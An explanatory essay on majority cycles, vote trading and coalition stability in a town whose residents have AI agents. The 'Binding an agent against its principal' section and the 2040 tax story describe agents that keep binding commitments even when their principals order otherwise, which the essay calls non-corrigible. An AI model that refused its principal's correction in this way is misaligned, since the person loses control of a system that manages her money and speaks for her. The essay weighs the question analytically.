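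| Nobody loses twice | 0% | 80% | More than 62.5% |

If people are as likely to care more about the issue they win as about the one they lose, only half will join the trade, and with two issues it always fails. A cycle therefore requires people to feel their losses more strongly than their victories. This is plausible because many measures help many people slightly and hurt a few badly, as the tax on the factory owners did.

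The more issues there are, the more likely it is that some combination of them will work, although Miller expects very large packages to be harder to assemble. Ten yes-or-no questions can form 1,013 packages of two or more, and 20 questions can form more than a million. A party leader has time to explore only a handful, while agents could check them all. But the agents would have to know how much their principals care about each question, which the agents in the Stanford class rarely did.

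### Why instability may keep losers in the game

Social choice theorists have mostly regarded majority cycles as a defect, because a society that has them seems as irrational as a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Miller's 1983 article suggested instead that collective rationality may not be an ideal worth endorsing, since the overlapping divisions that pluralists praise are the ones that tend to produce cycles. If a new majority can always overturn an outcome, today's losers have a reason to keep taking part, which may help the political system survive.

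A cycle also means that no voter can be a permanent winner or loser in comparisons between whole packages. If a voter always won, the majority's ranking would match hers, and if she always lost, it would be the reverse of hers. Neither ranking can run in a circle if her preferences are consistent.

With separate votes, 15% of the cross-cutting society lose both questions. Suppose instead that the society keeps moving around the cycle, spending a third of its time with both measures, a third with one and a third with neither, and that it alternates between the tax and the ban as the single measure. Every group then gets its way on one of the two questions on average, but the average voter wins 1.0 questions instead of 1.2. Miller later conceded that an equal distribution of satisfaction probably promotes stability only if people are also reasonably satisfied.

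Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes political scientist Adam Przeworski's similar idea that democracy combines predictable rules with unpredictable results. Losers accept defeat because they might win the next election under the same rules. This explains parties' behaviour better than a factory owner's, because a party can wait four years for another chance, but an owner whose firm goes bankrupt under this year's tax gains little from its repeal next year.

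In the reinforcing society, the 55% who want both measures cannot lose to a trade over those two questions, so their opponents have to find a third question that divides the majority. Suppose 10% of all voters are in this majority but care more about saving a village school than about the tax and the ban together. The other 45% can offer to save the school in return for dropping both measures, and the package wins with 55%. Grofman and Uhlaner (1985), in *Metapreferences and the Reasons for Stability in Social Choice*, call this a Riker-move, after William Riker, who thought one was almost always possible in principle. Agents could search for such a question systematically, so a majority based on a few shared opinions might struggle to stay together.

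### Who decides where the cycle stops?

Riker was much more pessimistic about cycles. He argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that because of them, the idea that voting reveals the will of the people makes no sense. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, who rejects this view, summarizes it as the claim that democratic outcomes are arbitrary and meaningless, partly because they can depend on the path a society takes to reach them.

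In the cross-cutting society, for example, suppose the chair chooses the order in which the council votes on the three packages in the cycle. The council first votes between two of them, then between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if people vote sincerely | Result if people look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both against neither | The tax alone | The tax alone | Both |
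| The tax alone against neither | Both | Both | Neither |
| Both against the tax alone | Neither | Neither | The tax alone |

A chair who knows everyone's preferences can get any of the three results. Agents would be better than most people at looking ahead, but this only changes which order of votes the chair should choose. In the first row, for example, voters who look ahead know that "neither" would lose to the tax alone in the second vote, so those who prefer both measures to the tax alone vote for "both" in the first vote. Controlling the agenda would still be valuable in a society with perfect coordination, and the residents would need a rule about who controls it.

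Researchers have almost never observed the majority cycles that theory predicts. Grofman and Uhlaner review several explanations. Legislatures restrict which amendments members may propose, and party leaders often reduce a decision to two options. People fit new conflicts into familiar categories, and if they don't know one another's preferences, nobody may notice that a cycle exists. Grofman and Uhlaner add that people care about how a group decides as well as what it decides. They may want to honour a commitment, or dislike reopening a settled question, even when a better outcome is available.

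Agents would weaken some of these restraints much more than others. They could discover preferences that voters don't know about and link questions that nobody thinks to connect, but they would not automatically change the rules on amendments. If a principal dislikes reopening old decisions, a loyal agent should respect that, so that reluctance could survive even perfect coordination.

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie argues that cycles and agenda control are not common or harmful enough to undermine democracy. He also rejects Riker's best-known historical case, in which Riker blamed the American Civil War on politicians who introduced slavery as a new dimension of conflict.

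In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) argues that Mackie confuses two kinds of cycle in part of his case. A static cycle is a pattern in people's preferences. A dynamic cycle occurs when the group actually changes its policy from A to B, then to C and back to A. Laboratory committees often settle on a policy even when experimenters give them preferences that form a cycle. This shows that static cycles need not lead to dynamic ones, but not that static cycles are rare.

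Miller's argument has a gap. In a static cycle, some majority always prefers another package, but the losers benefit only if somebody finds that package, assembles the majority and gets a vote on it. That takes effort, so it may seldom happen now. Agents could turn static cycles into dynamic ones, which would give losers more real chances to win but make taxes and regulations harder to predict.

Ingham nevertheless defends popular rule. In his view, the absence of a single popular will is a more serious problem for theories that limit citizens to choosing their leaders than for direct democracy. His later *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019) argues that citizens can still control leaders, because several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. In the cross-cutting society, for instance, a mayor who wants to be re-elected might have to worry about the 60% who want the tax,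 the 60% who want the ban and the 65% who would rather have neither than both. Each majority has some power over her, even though she cannot satisfy them all. Ingham's *Social Choice and Popular Control* offers a model in which majorities have such control even when politicians only redistribute money and every distribution would lose to another.

This answers Riker well, but it does not address Madison's concern about what majorities would do with their control. Someone who belongs to none of the majorities a mayor fears could still lose everything.

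### More dimensions, more ways to form a majority

Cycles become more common when policies vary by degree along several dimensions. If people disagree only about a tax rate, and each prefers rates closer to their own ideal, the middle voter's preferred rate defeats every other. With two or more dimensions, Ingham explains, a policy that defeats every other almost never exists, and when one does, a tiny change in people's preferences is enough to eliminate it. Each extra dimension gives people more opportunities to trade what matters less to them for what matters more.

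In the 1970s, Richard McKelvey represented policies as points in a space and assumed that people prefer whichever policy is nearer to their ideal. He proved that if every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, a series of such votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that almost everybody dislikes. A simpler case, in which three districts of equal size divide $300,000, shows how.

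| | District A | District B | District C | In favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | |
| First vote | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 | A and B |
| Second vote | $0 | $151,000 | $149,000 | B and C |
| Third vote | $1,000 | $0 | $299,000 | A and C |

Two-thirds of the voters support each change, yet after three votes one district has almost everything. Agents in A and B that looked three votes ahead would refuse the first change if they expected the other two changes to follow. But the same foresight would help an agent in C plan the sequence.

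In practice, majority rule reaches only some of the possible outcomes, even when preferences cycle. Grofman and Uhlaner cite research in which proposals are more likely to come up if more people prefer them to the existing policy, and outcomes then stay within a fairly small area most of the time. In a later article, Grofman argues that stable outcomes should be quite likely under majority rule, and that manipulation is less common than many theorists claim. McKelvey's result is therefore most worrying where one person or company controls which proposals reach a vote. Extreme outcomes are less likely if everybody's agent can make proposals.

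A society could also require more than a simple majority to change a policy, but this doesn't always prevent cycles. Ingham notes that if there are at least as many options as people, it is possible that whichever option a group chooses, everybody except one person prefers some other option.

The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found conditions, published in 1988, under which a moderately higher threshold is enough. They assumed that people prefer policies nearer to their ideals, and that these ideals are spread over the space without separate clusters. In the simplest case, people are spread evenly over a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. In a space of *n* dimensions, no rival can then win more than

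1 − (n / (n + 1))^n

of the votes against the policy that lies at the average of everyone's ideals.

| Dimensions | Largest possible vote against the average policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 61.4% |
| No limit | 63.2% |

The limit can be slightly higher if people are spread unevenly. If the density of people halfway between any two positions in the region is at least the average of the densities at those positions, the limit is the one for a space with one more dimension. On a single line, this raises the limit from 50% to 55.6%. The limit still never exceeds 63.2%, however many dimensions there are.

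The two-dimensional figure in the table comes from a triangle with people spread evenly over it. A rival to the average policy wins the votes of everyone on its side of a line midway between the two. The rival does best when it lies just off the average point, directly toward one edge of the triangle. The line then runs parallel to that edge and cuts off a smaller triangle at the opposite corner, with two-thirds of the height and therefore 4/9 of the area. The remaining 5/9, or 55.6%, vote for the rival.

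This result is reassuring if agents record many dimensions of opinion, because the threshold never has to exceed 64%, however many they add. But its assumptions exclude some of the most dangerous cases. The logroll in the cross-cutting society won 65% of the vote with only two dimensions, because the voters were in four separate clusters and each measure had to pass in full or fail. Dividing money among three districts also has two dimensions, since the first two shares determine the third, and every change in the example won two-thirds of the votes. A 64% rule would not have stopped the logroll or any of those changes. It would also let a group of just over 36% block any change, whether or not the existing policy was fair.

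### The people left out of the trade

Although logrolling can cause instability, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) because it takes into account how strongly people feel. An ordinary majority vote gives someone who barely cares the same weight as someone whose livelihood is at stake. As Miller recounts, they argued that a vote is an economic good like any other, and that trading it usually leads to a more desirable result.

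Their argument works for some versions of the cross-cutting society. Suppose voters in the two mixed groups value winning on the question they care about more at $300 and winning on the other at $100, while everyone else values each question at $100. For every 100 voters, passing both measures is worth $12,000 to the people who get their way, and passing neither is worth $18,000, so the logroll produces the better result. But if the 35% who want both measures value each at $400, passing both is worth $33,000, and the same trade destroys $15,000 of value. The traders have no reason to consider this loss because it falls on other people.

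Tullock also claimed that the problem of cycles disappears where logrolling is normal. Several later writers independently reached almost the opposite conclusion, and Miller's proof about coalitions of minorities shows why.

In 1973 Riker and Steven Brams showed that vote trading can leave even the traders worse off. Suppose three council members decide six proposals, and each pair makes one trade. In each trade, both members give up a proposal worth $100 to them to win one worth $300, and the third member loses two proposals worth $250 each. After all three trades, each member has gained $400 from their own two trades and lost $500 from the other, a net loss of $100.

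| Trade between | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +$200 | +$200 | −$500 |
| A and C | +$200 | −$500 | +$200 |
| B and C | −$500 | +$200 | +$200 |
| Total | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

The members of each pair gain $200 apiece by trading, whatever the other members do, yet all three end up worse off than if nobody had traded. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can also occur when decisions require unanimity. Agents that arranged deals only in pairs could routinely incur such losses. If the three agents could negotiate together, they would all prefer an agreement not to trade, although each pair would still be tempted to break it.

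Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, revived this research after some 40 years in which few people had worked on it. They treat votes like physical ballots, each marked with the proposal it is for, and let any group exchange ballots if every member of the group prefers the new outcome. One of their examples has five voters, who assign these values to the passage of two proposals:

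| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposal B | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Without trading, both proposals pass by three votes to two. Voter 3 mainly wants to stop A and voter 4 mainly wants to stop B. Voter 3 gives voter 4 a ballot on B in return for one on A, and both proposals fail. Voters 1 and 2, who prefer passing both to passing neither, now make a similar swap, and both proposals pass again. The trading then stops because voters 3 and 4, who would like to reverse the result again, have each already given away the ballot that the other would need.

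Casella and Palfrey prove that there is always some sequence of trades that ends in a stable allocation of ballots, meaning one that no group can improve on for all its members. If groups of any size can form, the outcome also avoids Riker and Brams's paradox, because no other outcome would be better for everyone. But the process may miss an outcome that a majority prefers to every alternative, except in special cases such as three voters or two proposals. A stable allocation can also be highly unequal. For example, if one person holds a majority of the ballots on every proposal, that person has no reason to trade, and nobody else can change the results.

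The example helps settle an old dispute over whether vote trading implies a majority cycle. *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (Koehler, 1975) argued that the conditions for the two are logically equivalent. In the example, a majority prefers passing both proposals to every alternative, so there is no cycle. Voters 3 and 4 can still gain from a trade because each proposal passes by only one vote. Miller's distinction explains this, since a logroll by a whole majority against the result of separate votes implies a cycle, but a trade between a few pivotal voters does not.

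In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2021) let pairs of laboratory participants exchange votes and found that their holdings moved towards the stable allocations the theory predicts. An earlier version of the study, Casella and Palfrey (2017), reported only weak support for the predicted steps along the way. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where trading ends than of how people get there, and they used committees much smaller than a town.

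### Promises, payments and vote markets

Voters in this model cannot take back a ballot once it is cast, but they can break a promise about a later vote. Suppose the cross-cutting society votes on the ban first. The people who want only the ban keep their side of the bargain and vote against it, so it fails. The people who want only the tax now have what they wanted most, the ban's defeat, and would do best to break their promise and support the tax. The tax then passes, and their partners lose both votes. Partners who foresee this will refuse the deal.

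Legislators can guard against broken vote trades by putting both questions into one bill, or by relying on colleagues to value their reputations. If AI agents could enforce a deal that spans several votes, many logrolls that now fail for lack of trust would succeed. Enforcement could also stop a majority cycle by preventing people from joining the next majority. Whether it helps today's losers therefore depends largely on how long the promises last.

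Agents who feel strongly about an issue could also buy votes on it with money. This seems more flexible than logrolling, since they don't have to find someone with the opposite priorities. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, studied a market in which people buy and sell votes before deciding a single yes-or-no question. In the equilibrium they describe, whenever votes are traded, one person ends up with enough to decide alone. They also found that the market can leave people worse off overall than ordinary majority voting.

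Coordination through leaders does not fully solve this. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, compared an anonymous market with one in which the leaders of two opposing groups arrange the trades. Neither was fully efficient, for opposite reasons. If everyone could coordinate perfectly, they could in principle agree on the most valuable result and compensate the losers. But, as with payments for clean air, they would have a reason to misstate how much they cared about the result.

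Organizations that run on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, could provide a partial test of these theories. Their members typically vote with digital tokens, and software could hold back a traded vote and the payment for it until both sides have delivered. Researchers could then see which accounts bought votes, at what price, and whether the same accounts kept winning. The comparison with a town would be imperfect because rich members can hold more tokens and therefore more votes, and members who dislike a decision can usually sell their tokens and leave. One person can also control several accounts, so the record would not necessarily show which people won.

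## Can binding agreements make one coalition permanent?

Agreements that nobody can break would stop a majority cycle, but they might also keep one coalition in power permanently. The simplest test is a game in which three blocs of equal size divide $100 a year by majority vote. Any two blocs can impose a division on the third, and each bloc cares only about its own share.

### Dividing $100 among three blocs

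If blocs A and B split $100 evenly and leave C with nothing, C can offer A $60 and keep $40, which A and C both prefer. B can then offer C $50, and the bargaining goes on. An equal three-way split doesn't last either, because any two blocs can raise their shares from $33 to $50 by dropping the third.

The core is the set of outcomes that no group can replace with one its members prefer. In this game the core is empty. Any two of the three blocs can take the whole $100, so a division in the core would have to give every pair at least $100. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least $300. That sum counts each bloc twice, so the blocs would need at least $150 between them, and they have only $100.

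Now suppose A and B bind themselves permanently as soon as they agree. If C offers A $99 a year, A has to refuse. A and C would both still prefer a different division, but A has given up the power to agree to one. C is no weaker than the others and has no unusual interests, but it loses every year because A and B signed first.

### Conventions that hold one bloc down

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that exclusion can persist even without binding agreements. They used what later writers call a stable set, which is a set of divisions where no group can use one division in the set to overturn another, and for every division outside the set, some group can overturn it with one inside.

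One stable set for the three blocs contains the three divisions in which two blocs get $50 each and the third gets nothing. Moving from one of these divisions to another helps only the bloc that had nothing, and one bloc can't impose a change alone. In any other division, at least two blocs have less than $50, so two of them can switch to $50 each.

Other stable sets discriminate against one bloc. C might always get $10, while A and B share the remaining $90 however they like. From a division of $45, $45 and $10, C could offer A $60 and keep $20. But A and B would then do better by returning C to $10, for example with $65 for A and $25 for B, so C's gain would not last. The convention also partly protects C. If A and B tried to cut C's share to $5, one of them could do better by making a deal with C that restored C's $10.

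C's fixed share could be any amount from zero to just under $50, and any of the three blocs could have the fixed share. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of each stable set as a standard of behaviour that a society might follow, and their theory does not predict which one it will follow. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, interprets a stable set as the outcomes that all the players find plausible. A division is implausible exactly when some group would replace it with a plausible one. On this reading, C gets $10 largely because everyone expects it to.

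Some games have no stable set. William Lucas published one with ten players in 1967. In Nisan's account, three of the players keep passing a loss to one another, while two others gain steadily as it circulates.

### From 45% to 51%

Blocs of unequal size can have equal power. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures each player's average contribution when players join a coalition in random order. In a majority vote, a bloc's Shapley value is the share of orders in which its arrival creates a majority.

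| Votes held by the three blocs | Who can form a majority | Shapley values | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 35% and 20% | Any two blocs | One-third each | Empty |
| 51%, 29% and 20% | The largest bloc, alone or with others | 1, 0 and 0 | The largest bloc takes everything |

In the first row, the second bloc to arrive always creates the majority, and each bloc comes second in two of the six possible orders. The bloc with 20% therefore has as much power as the bloc with 45%. In the second row, the largest bloc is only six percentage points larger, but it now has a majority without a partner, so it creates the majority in all six orders.

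This calculation treats each bloc as a single player. If the 510 members of a 51% bloc in a town of 1,000 decide separately, each resident has a Shapley value of one-thousandth, and any ten members can end the bloc's majority by leaving. A binding pact turns the 510 into a single player with a value of 1 and leaves the other 490 residents with no power.

A binding pact can also leave one partner in control of it. If the blocs with 45% and 35% sign a pact that settles questions by internal vote, the larger bloc always wins, because it has 45 of the pact's 80 votes. The smaller bloc would go from a third of the power to none. Its agent should refuse to sign unless the pact also fixes how the partners will share what they win.

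### The argument for permanent domination

The claim that perfect coordination leads to a permanent ruling coalition depends on five premises:

1. Agents can find a group large enough to decide most questions.
2. Its members gain more by excluding the rest than by including everyone.
3. They bind themselves before outsiders can win any of them over.
4. Afterwards no member can leave, and no outside authority can release the members.
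5. The group remains a majority as people die, arrive and change their minds.

If all five premises hold, the same people will be on the winning side of most votes for as long as the pact lasts. Perfect coordination guarantees the first premise and makes the third and fourth possible. The second and fifth depend on what people are dividing and on how the population changes.

### Rival offers and defensive pledges

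If agents can sign a deal instantly, the losers' agents may get no chance to reply. The town could require a month between an offer and a signature to give everyone time to make a counter-offer. If A demanded $60 of the $100 during that month, B and C could leave A out and take $50 each. Rival offers push the winners towards equal shares, but two blocs will still sign at the end of the month and leave the third with nothing.

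Binding agreements can also prevent an exclusive pact. If B and C each pledge never to join a majority that leaves any bloc with less than a third, A can't find a partner for such a pact. In a town of 1,000, an exclusive pact needs 501 members, so 500 residents who make this pledge can prevent it.

A resident has some reason to make the pledge if she doesn't know whether she would end up among the winners. A bloc with a two-thirds chance of getting $50 can expect $33, the same as from a risk-free equal split. But people who already know they would be among the winners don't have this reason. If the factory owners are the obvious target, their neighbours risk nothing by staying free to join a pact against the owners. Defensive pledges are therefore most likely to succeed in a society with many overlapping divisions, where few people can be sure of staying in the majority.

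### When including everyone creates more

In the division game, including everyone creates no extra money. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in which including everyone does create extra money, but the core is still empty. They meant it to challenge Coase's argument that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient agreement no matter who starts with the legal rights.

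Two factories, one small and one large, have a right to pollute, and their smoke harms a laundry. On their own, the small factory earns $3,000 per period, the large one $8,000 and the laundry $24,000. By coordinating, the two factories can earn $15,000 together, the laundry and the small factory $31,000, and the laundry and the large factory $36,000. If both factories close, the laundry earns $40,000, which is the highest total possible. Coase (1981) repeats these figures in his reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*.

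The laundry could pay the small factory $4,750 and the large one $9,750 to close, and keep $25,500. But the laundry and the large factory would then have $35,250 between them and could get $36,000 from a separate deal. The small factory would next try to win one of them back. No division of the $40,000 would stop this. The three pairs could get $15,000, $31,000 and $36,000 on their own, and because each firm belongs to two pairs, satisfying all three pairs would take half the sum, or $41,000. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would go on making new contracts endlessly.

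Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He calculated what the firms would earn if they kept replacing one two-firm deal with another and split each gain equally.

| Arrangement | Small factory | Large factory | Laundry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | $3,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $35,000 |
| Endless two-firm deals, on average | $4,333 | $9,333 | $25,333 | $39,000 |
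| Both factories close for payment | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 | $40,000 |

All three firms do best in the last row, so they have a reason to make that agreement hold. Coase found it peculiar that the contracts in the example lasted only as long as the parties wanted to keep them. He suggested a contract lasting several years, with penalties. A factory that reopened would owe the laundry $10,000 per period, and the laundry would owe $20,000 per period to any factory it left out of a two-firm deal. With these penalties, no firm would gain by leaving the agreement.

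His reply shows that binding can preserve an agreement that includes everyone, but not that the firms would sign that agreement first. The laundry and the large factory could bind themselves to each other and then bargain with the small factory as a unit. Paying the small factory to close would still create $1,000 more, and splitting that gain equally would give it $3,500 and the pair $36,500. This outcome is efficient and all three firms have agreed to it, but the small factory gets $1,250 less than in the last row of the table. An agreement that includes everyone can still contain a permanent ruling coalition.

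Bargaining costs would sometimes have prevented this. If every contract cost $2,000, however many firms signed it, a division of $4,000, $9,000 and $25,000 would be in the core. Separate deals would no longer pay, because the two firms making one would have to bear the whole cost. If agents could negotiate at no cost, this stability would disappear. But Aivazian and Callen pointed out in 2003 that costs that rise steeply with the number of signatories reduce stability, because they fall most heavily on the agreement that includes everyone.

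### The smallest majority and its turnover

Riker's size principle, from *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), predicts that winning coalitions will be no larger than necessary if one side's gain is the other's loss, members can divide the winnings freely, and everyone is rational and fully informed. If a majority in the town takes $1,000 from each outsider, a coalition of 600 gains $667 per member, while a coalition of 501 gains $996. Riker expected real coalitions to be larger because their leaders can't be sure who will stay loyal. Agents that knew exactly who had signed a binding agreement would need fewer extra members.

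The smallest possible majority is hard to make permanent. Suppose 2% of the town's voters die or move away each year, and the same number of newcomers replace them. After one year the pact has 491 members, and the other 509 voters can outvote it. To keep a majority for ten years without recruiting, the pact would have to start with about 614 members, and each would get only $629 in the first year.

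A pact could avoid this by recruiting about ten people a year before it needed them. Recruiting them might cost little, since an outsider who pays $1,000 a year in tax would gain from joining even if the pact only agreed to stop taxing her. But the outsiders' agents would know when the pact was about to lose its majority and could approach the same newcomers. A pact that recruits successfully might govern for generations, although its members would gradually change. It might also use its majority to take away newcomers' votes, and then its survival would no longer depend on coordination.

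Members' interests may also change during the pact. Over ten years, a member may lose her job, fall ill or start a business, and a pact that fixes every vote in advance can't adjust to that. If the members instead decide new questions by internal vote, 251 of the 501 can control the pact and through it the town. A loyal agent should therefore seek a short term, a right to leave, or a limit on what the pact may decide, because its principal could be one of the other 250. Each of these terms makes the coalition less permanent. Members will accept a long, unconditional pact only if they value the yearly gain highly or expect their interests to stay the same.

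### Why rulers cannot bind themselves

People usually rely on the state to enforce their agreements, but nobody can enforce a contract against the state's own rulers. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu used this to argue against a political Coase theorem, the idea that rulers and subjects will always agree on efficient policies and compensate the losers, whoever holds power. A ruler who promises a moderate tax can raise it after the subjects have invested, and subjects who foresee this will not invest. Rulers may also block reforms that could make everyone richer, because they would lose power and the new rulers could not credibly promise to compensate them.

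The laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports this reasoning. More opportunities to commit led to better results for the group, even when only some players had them and when the players had to redistribute political power to use them.

The same weakness affects a pact to rule the town. Suppose 501 members sign a pact that the courts will enforce, with a large fine for anyone who votes against it. The 499 outsiders need only two of the signers to form a new majority, and they can promise those two immunity because the new majority can pass a law cancelling both the pact and the fine. A constitutional rule against cancelling contracts would prevent this, but a rule that usually protects minorities from the majority would then be protecting the majority's pact.

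A permanent coalition therefore needs either legal enforcement that a new majority can't remove or enforcement outside the law. Krier would have courts enforce agents' contracts, but he also suggests automated escrows and reputation systems for contracts that would cost more to enforce than they are worth. An escrow holds money until the parties have met agreed conditions, so the members of a ruling coalition might use one to punish defectors without going to court.

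### The fear of being next

Members who can't make binding agreements may refuse to exclude anyone because they could be excluded next. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, analyses this problem. In its model, any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else from government, and those removed have no power afterwards.

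Suppose three ministers have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could remove the other. The weaker partner in every pair foresees this and refuses to join. All three ministers therefore stay in office, although none of them cares about the others.

If a fourth minister has 10 units, the first three have 12 of the 22 and can remove him. They can then trust one another, for the reason just given. The fourth minister is the strongest, but he loses everything because none of the others would side with someone who could remove any one or two of them afterwards.

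In a democracy, people who lose a vote can still vote next time. Members of a coalition of 501 are therefore fairly safe from one another, because dropping anyone would cost the coalition its majority. Members of a coalition of 700 are less safe, since the others could drop as many as 199 of them.

If the winners could take away the losers' votes, the ministers' reasoning would apply to the town. With equal votes, a ruling group is then stable if its size is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). In a town of 1,000, a group of 512 could disenfranchise the other 488 and stop there. The next smaller stable size is 256, which is only half of 512, so a group that size would lack the majority it needs to purge the rest. A group of 501 would be less stable, because 256 of its members would form a majority and could purge the others.

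With binding agreements, two of the three original ministers could promise never to turn on each other, which would remove this fear and leave the third unprotected. Madison thought that people with an unjust purpose distrust one another, and in this model only that distrust protects the third minister.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

Agents might be able to make promises credible by showing one another how they work. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting.

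Suppose, for example, that two councillors have promised to support each other's projects. If both keep the promise, each gains $200. If only one keeps it, he loses $100 and the other gains $300. If both break it, neither gains anything. Each does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. Now suppose that each submits a program that keeps the promise if the other program is identical and breaks it otherwise. If one councillor switches to a different program, his partner's program breaks the promise, and he gets nothing or loses $100. Neither therefore has a reason to switch, and both get $200.

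An exact comparison is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single space don't count as identical. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a kind of program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so the two need not be identical.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support a wide range of outcomes, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against everyone else. In the division game, a single bloc can secure nothing against the other two, so programs could support either an equal split or a permanent pact between any two blocs. Nisan thinks that knowing the players' source code would leave far fewer possible equilibria. The two claims are compatible because many results are possible while players are still free to choose their programs, and knowing which programs they have chosen can settle the result.

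Current AI agents fit this theory poorly. A large language model contains billions of numbers, and inspecting them does not reliably reveal what it will do. Each party would also need evidence that the program it inspected is the one running. Only people vote in the scenario, so even if an agent commits itself to making an offer or a payment, its principal may still vote however she likes in a secret ballot.

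Members of a pact could partly get round the secret ballot with a collective penalty. Each of the 501 would deposit $1,000, and all would lose their deposits if a measure the pact supported got fewer than 501 votes. Nobody would need to know who had defected. However, one member who forgot to vote could cost the group $501,000, and an outsider who voted for the measure by mistake could hide a defection. Careful members might insist on a larger coalition, but that would reduce everyone's share, and a single defection would no longer trigger the penalty.

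### Binding an agent against its principal

A strictly binding pact may require an agent to disobey the person it serves. Suppose a resident tells her agent to join the pact and later changes her mind. If the agent follows her new instructions, the pact never bound her. If it refuses, she has lost control of an AI system that may manage her money and speak in her name. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, change its instructions and switch it off. An agent that refused would not be corrigible in any matter the pact covered. If it had misunderstood her original instruction, she could not correct the mistake.

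Several compromises are possible. The agent could make only very brief commitments, such as completing a purchase. It could obey any new instruction accepted by everyone who signed the agreement, although any one of them could then refuse to release the others from it. Or the principal could lock a deposit in a simple device that releases it only under agreed conditions, while the agent remained under her control.

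A deposit makes leaving a coalition expensive but not impossible. In the coalition of 501, one defection would defeat a measure that would take $499,000 a year from the outsiders. If a member's deposit is $5,000, the outsiders could reimburse her and pay her another $5,000 for about $20 each, though each would prefer to let the others pay. The remaining members would bid to keep her, since they have as much to lose as the outsiders. The deposit might have to approach $499,000 to guarantee that she stays, and few people have that much. Agents that stay under their principals' control can therefore support many useful contracts, but probably not a permanent pact among ordinary residents when the stakes are this high.

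### A tax agreement in 2040

A short story set on the American tax deadline, April 15, 2040, imagines agents that can make the strict kind of commitment. AI-assisted tax fraud has become too common for the tax authority to control, even with AI auditors. The authority therefore proposes an agreement in which taxpayers stop cheating, it does not prosecute past fraud, and Congress keeps tax rates reasonable. The agreement takes effect if 90% of the taxpayers in each income bracket sign. Without it, the government will run out of money and collapse.

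The main character asks his assistant whether he can be among the 10% who don't sign. It promises to try but says his chance is only 10%, because every other assistant wants the same for its user. He then suggests signing and cheating anyway. The assistant explains that its signature would prove a commitment it can never break, even if he orders it to. He can't use a different assistant to cheat either, because the agreement requires a signed copy of this year's return.

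Finally, he asks for lower taxes on his own bracket and higher taxes on the others. His assistant replies that many small groups of taxpayers are trying to get such a deal, and that competition between them stops any from succeeding. The proposal that nearly everyone can sign is the only one with a chance, so he agrees to it.

Competition can defeat a small group, as the story shows, but competition alone would not defeat a majority. In the division game, competition between offers ends once two blocs bind themselves to an agreement, which the story's assistants can do. The 90% rule better explains the happy ending. In a bracket with 1,000 taxpayers, any 101 can stop the agreement by refusing to sign. A coalition can't impose terms on them by outvoting them, because the government needs their honesty.

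Near-universal agreements therefore have the best chance when a small group can withhold something that everyone else needs. The factory's 50 owners can withhold the filter, because only they can install it, but they can't block the tax, because 501 other voters can impose it on them. The 90% rule also lets small groups demand special treatment. The assistant says that Congress won't reward people for breaking the law and that voters would resent it, so the story relies on political rules as well as bargaining.

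### Rights that nobody can trade away

Guaranteeing everyone a share limits what a ruling coalition can take. If each of the three blocs is guaranteed $20 of the $100, two of them can get at most $40 each by excluding the third. An equal three-way split would give each bloc about $33, so each winner gains about $7 from exclusion, compared with $17 without the guarantee. The core stays empty as long as anything remains to divide, but the excluded bloc keeps $20 and the winners have less reason to form a lasting pact.

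Assigning rights can also create a stable outcome where the core was empty. If the laundry has a right to clean air, it can earn $40,000 alone, and no coalition can offer it more. The endless recontracting stops, but the factories lose their income. In bargaining experiments reported by Aivazian and colleagues in 2009, participants with an empty core cycled through more rounds and reached more wasteful agreements, particularly when property rights were poorly defined. Clear rights make agreement easier, but people still have to decide who should have them.

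A right can protect its holder from a ruling pact only if the pact can't buy it or make giving it up a condition of membership. The most direct protection would be a rule that nobody can make a binding promise about a future vote. Residents could still promise each other money or services, but every voter would be free to leave a coalition at the next election, whatever her agent had signed. The rule would remove the fourth premise of the argument for permanent domination.

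The rule would also prevent some agreements that protect minorities. If the town's residents pay the factory owners to install a filter, the owners are safe only if the residents can also give up their power to pass the tax. Without binding votes, the owners would have to pay for the filter themselves and compensate everyone else. If the tax passed, they could stop doing both, and the tax's supporters would end up slightly worse off. The owners would be safe as long as they kept paying, but each would lose $5,850 a year instead of gaining $800. A right not to be singled out for taxation would protect them without payment.

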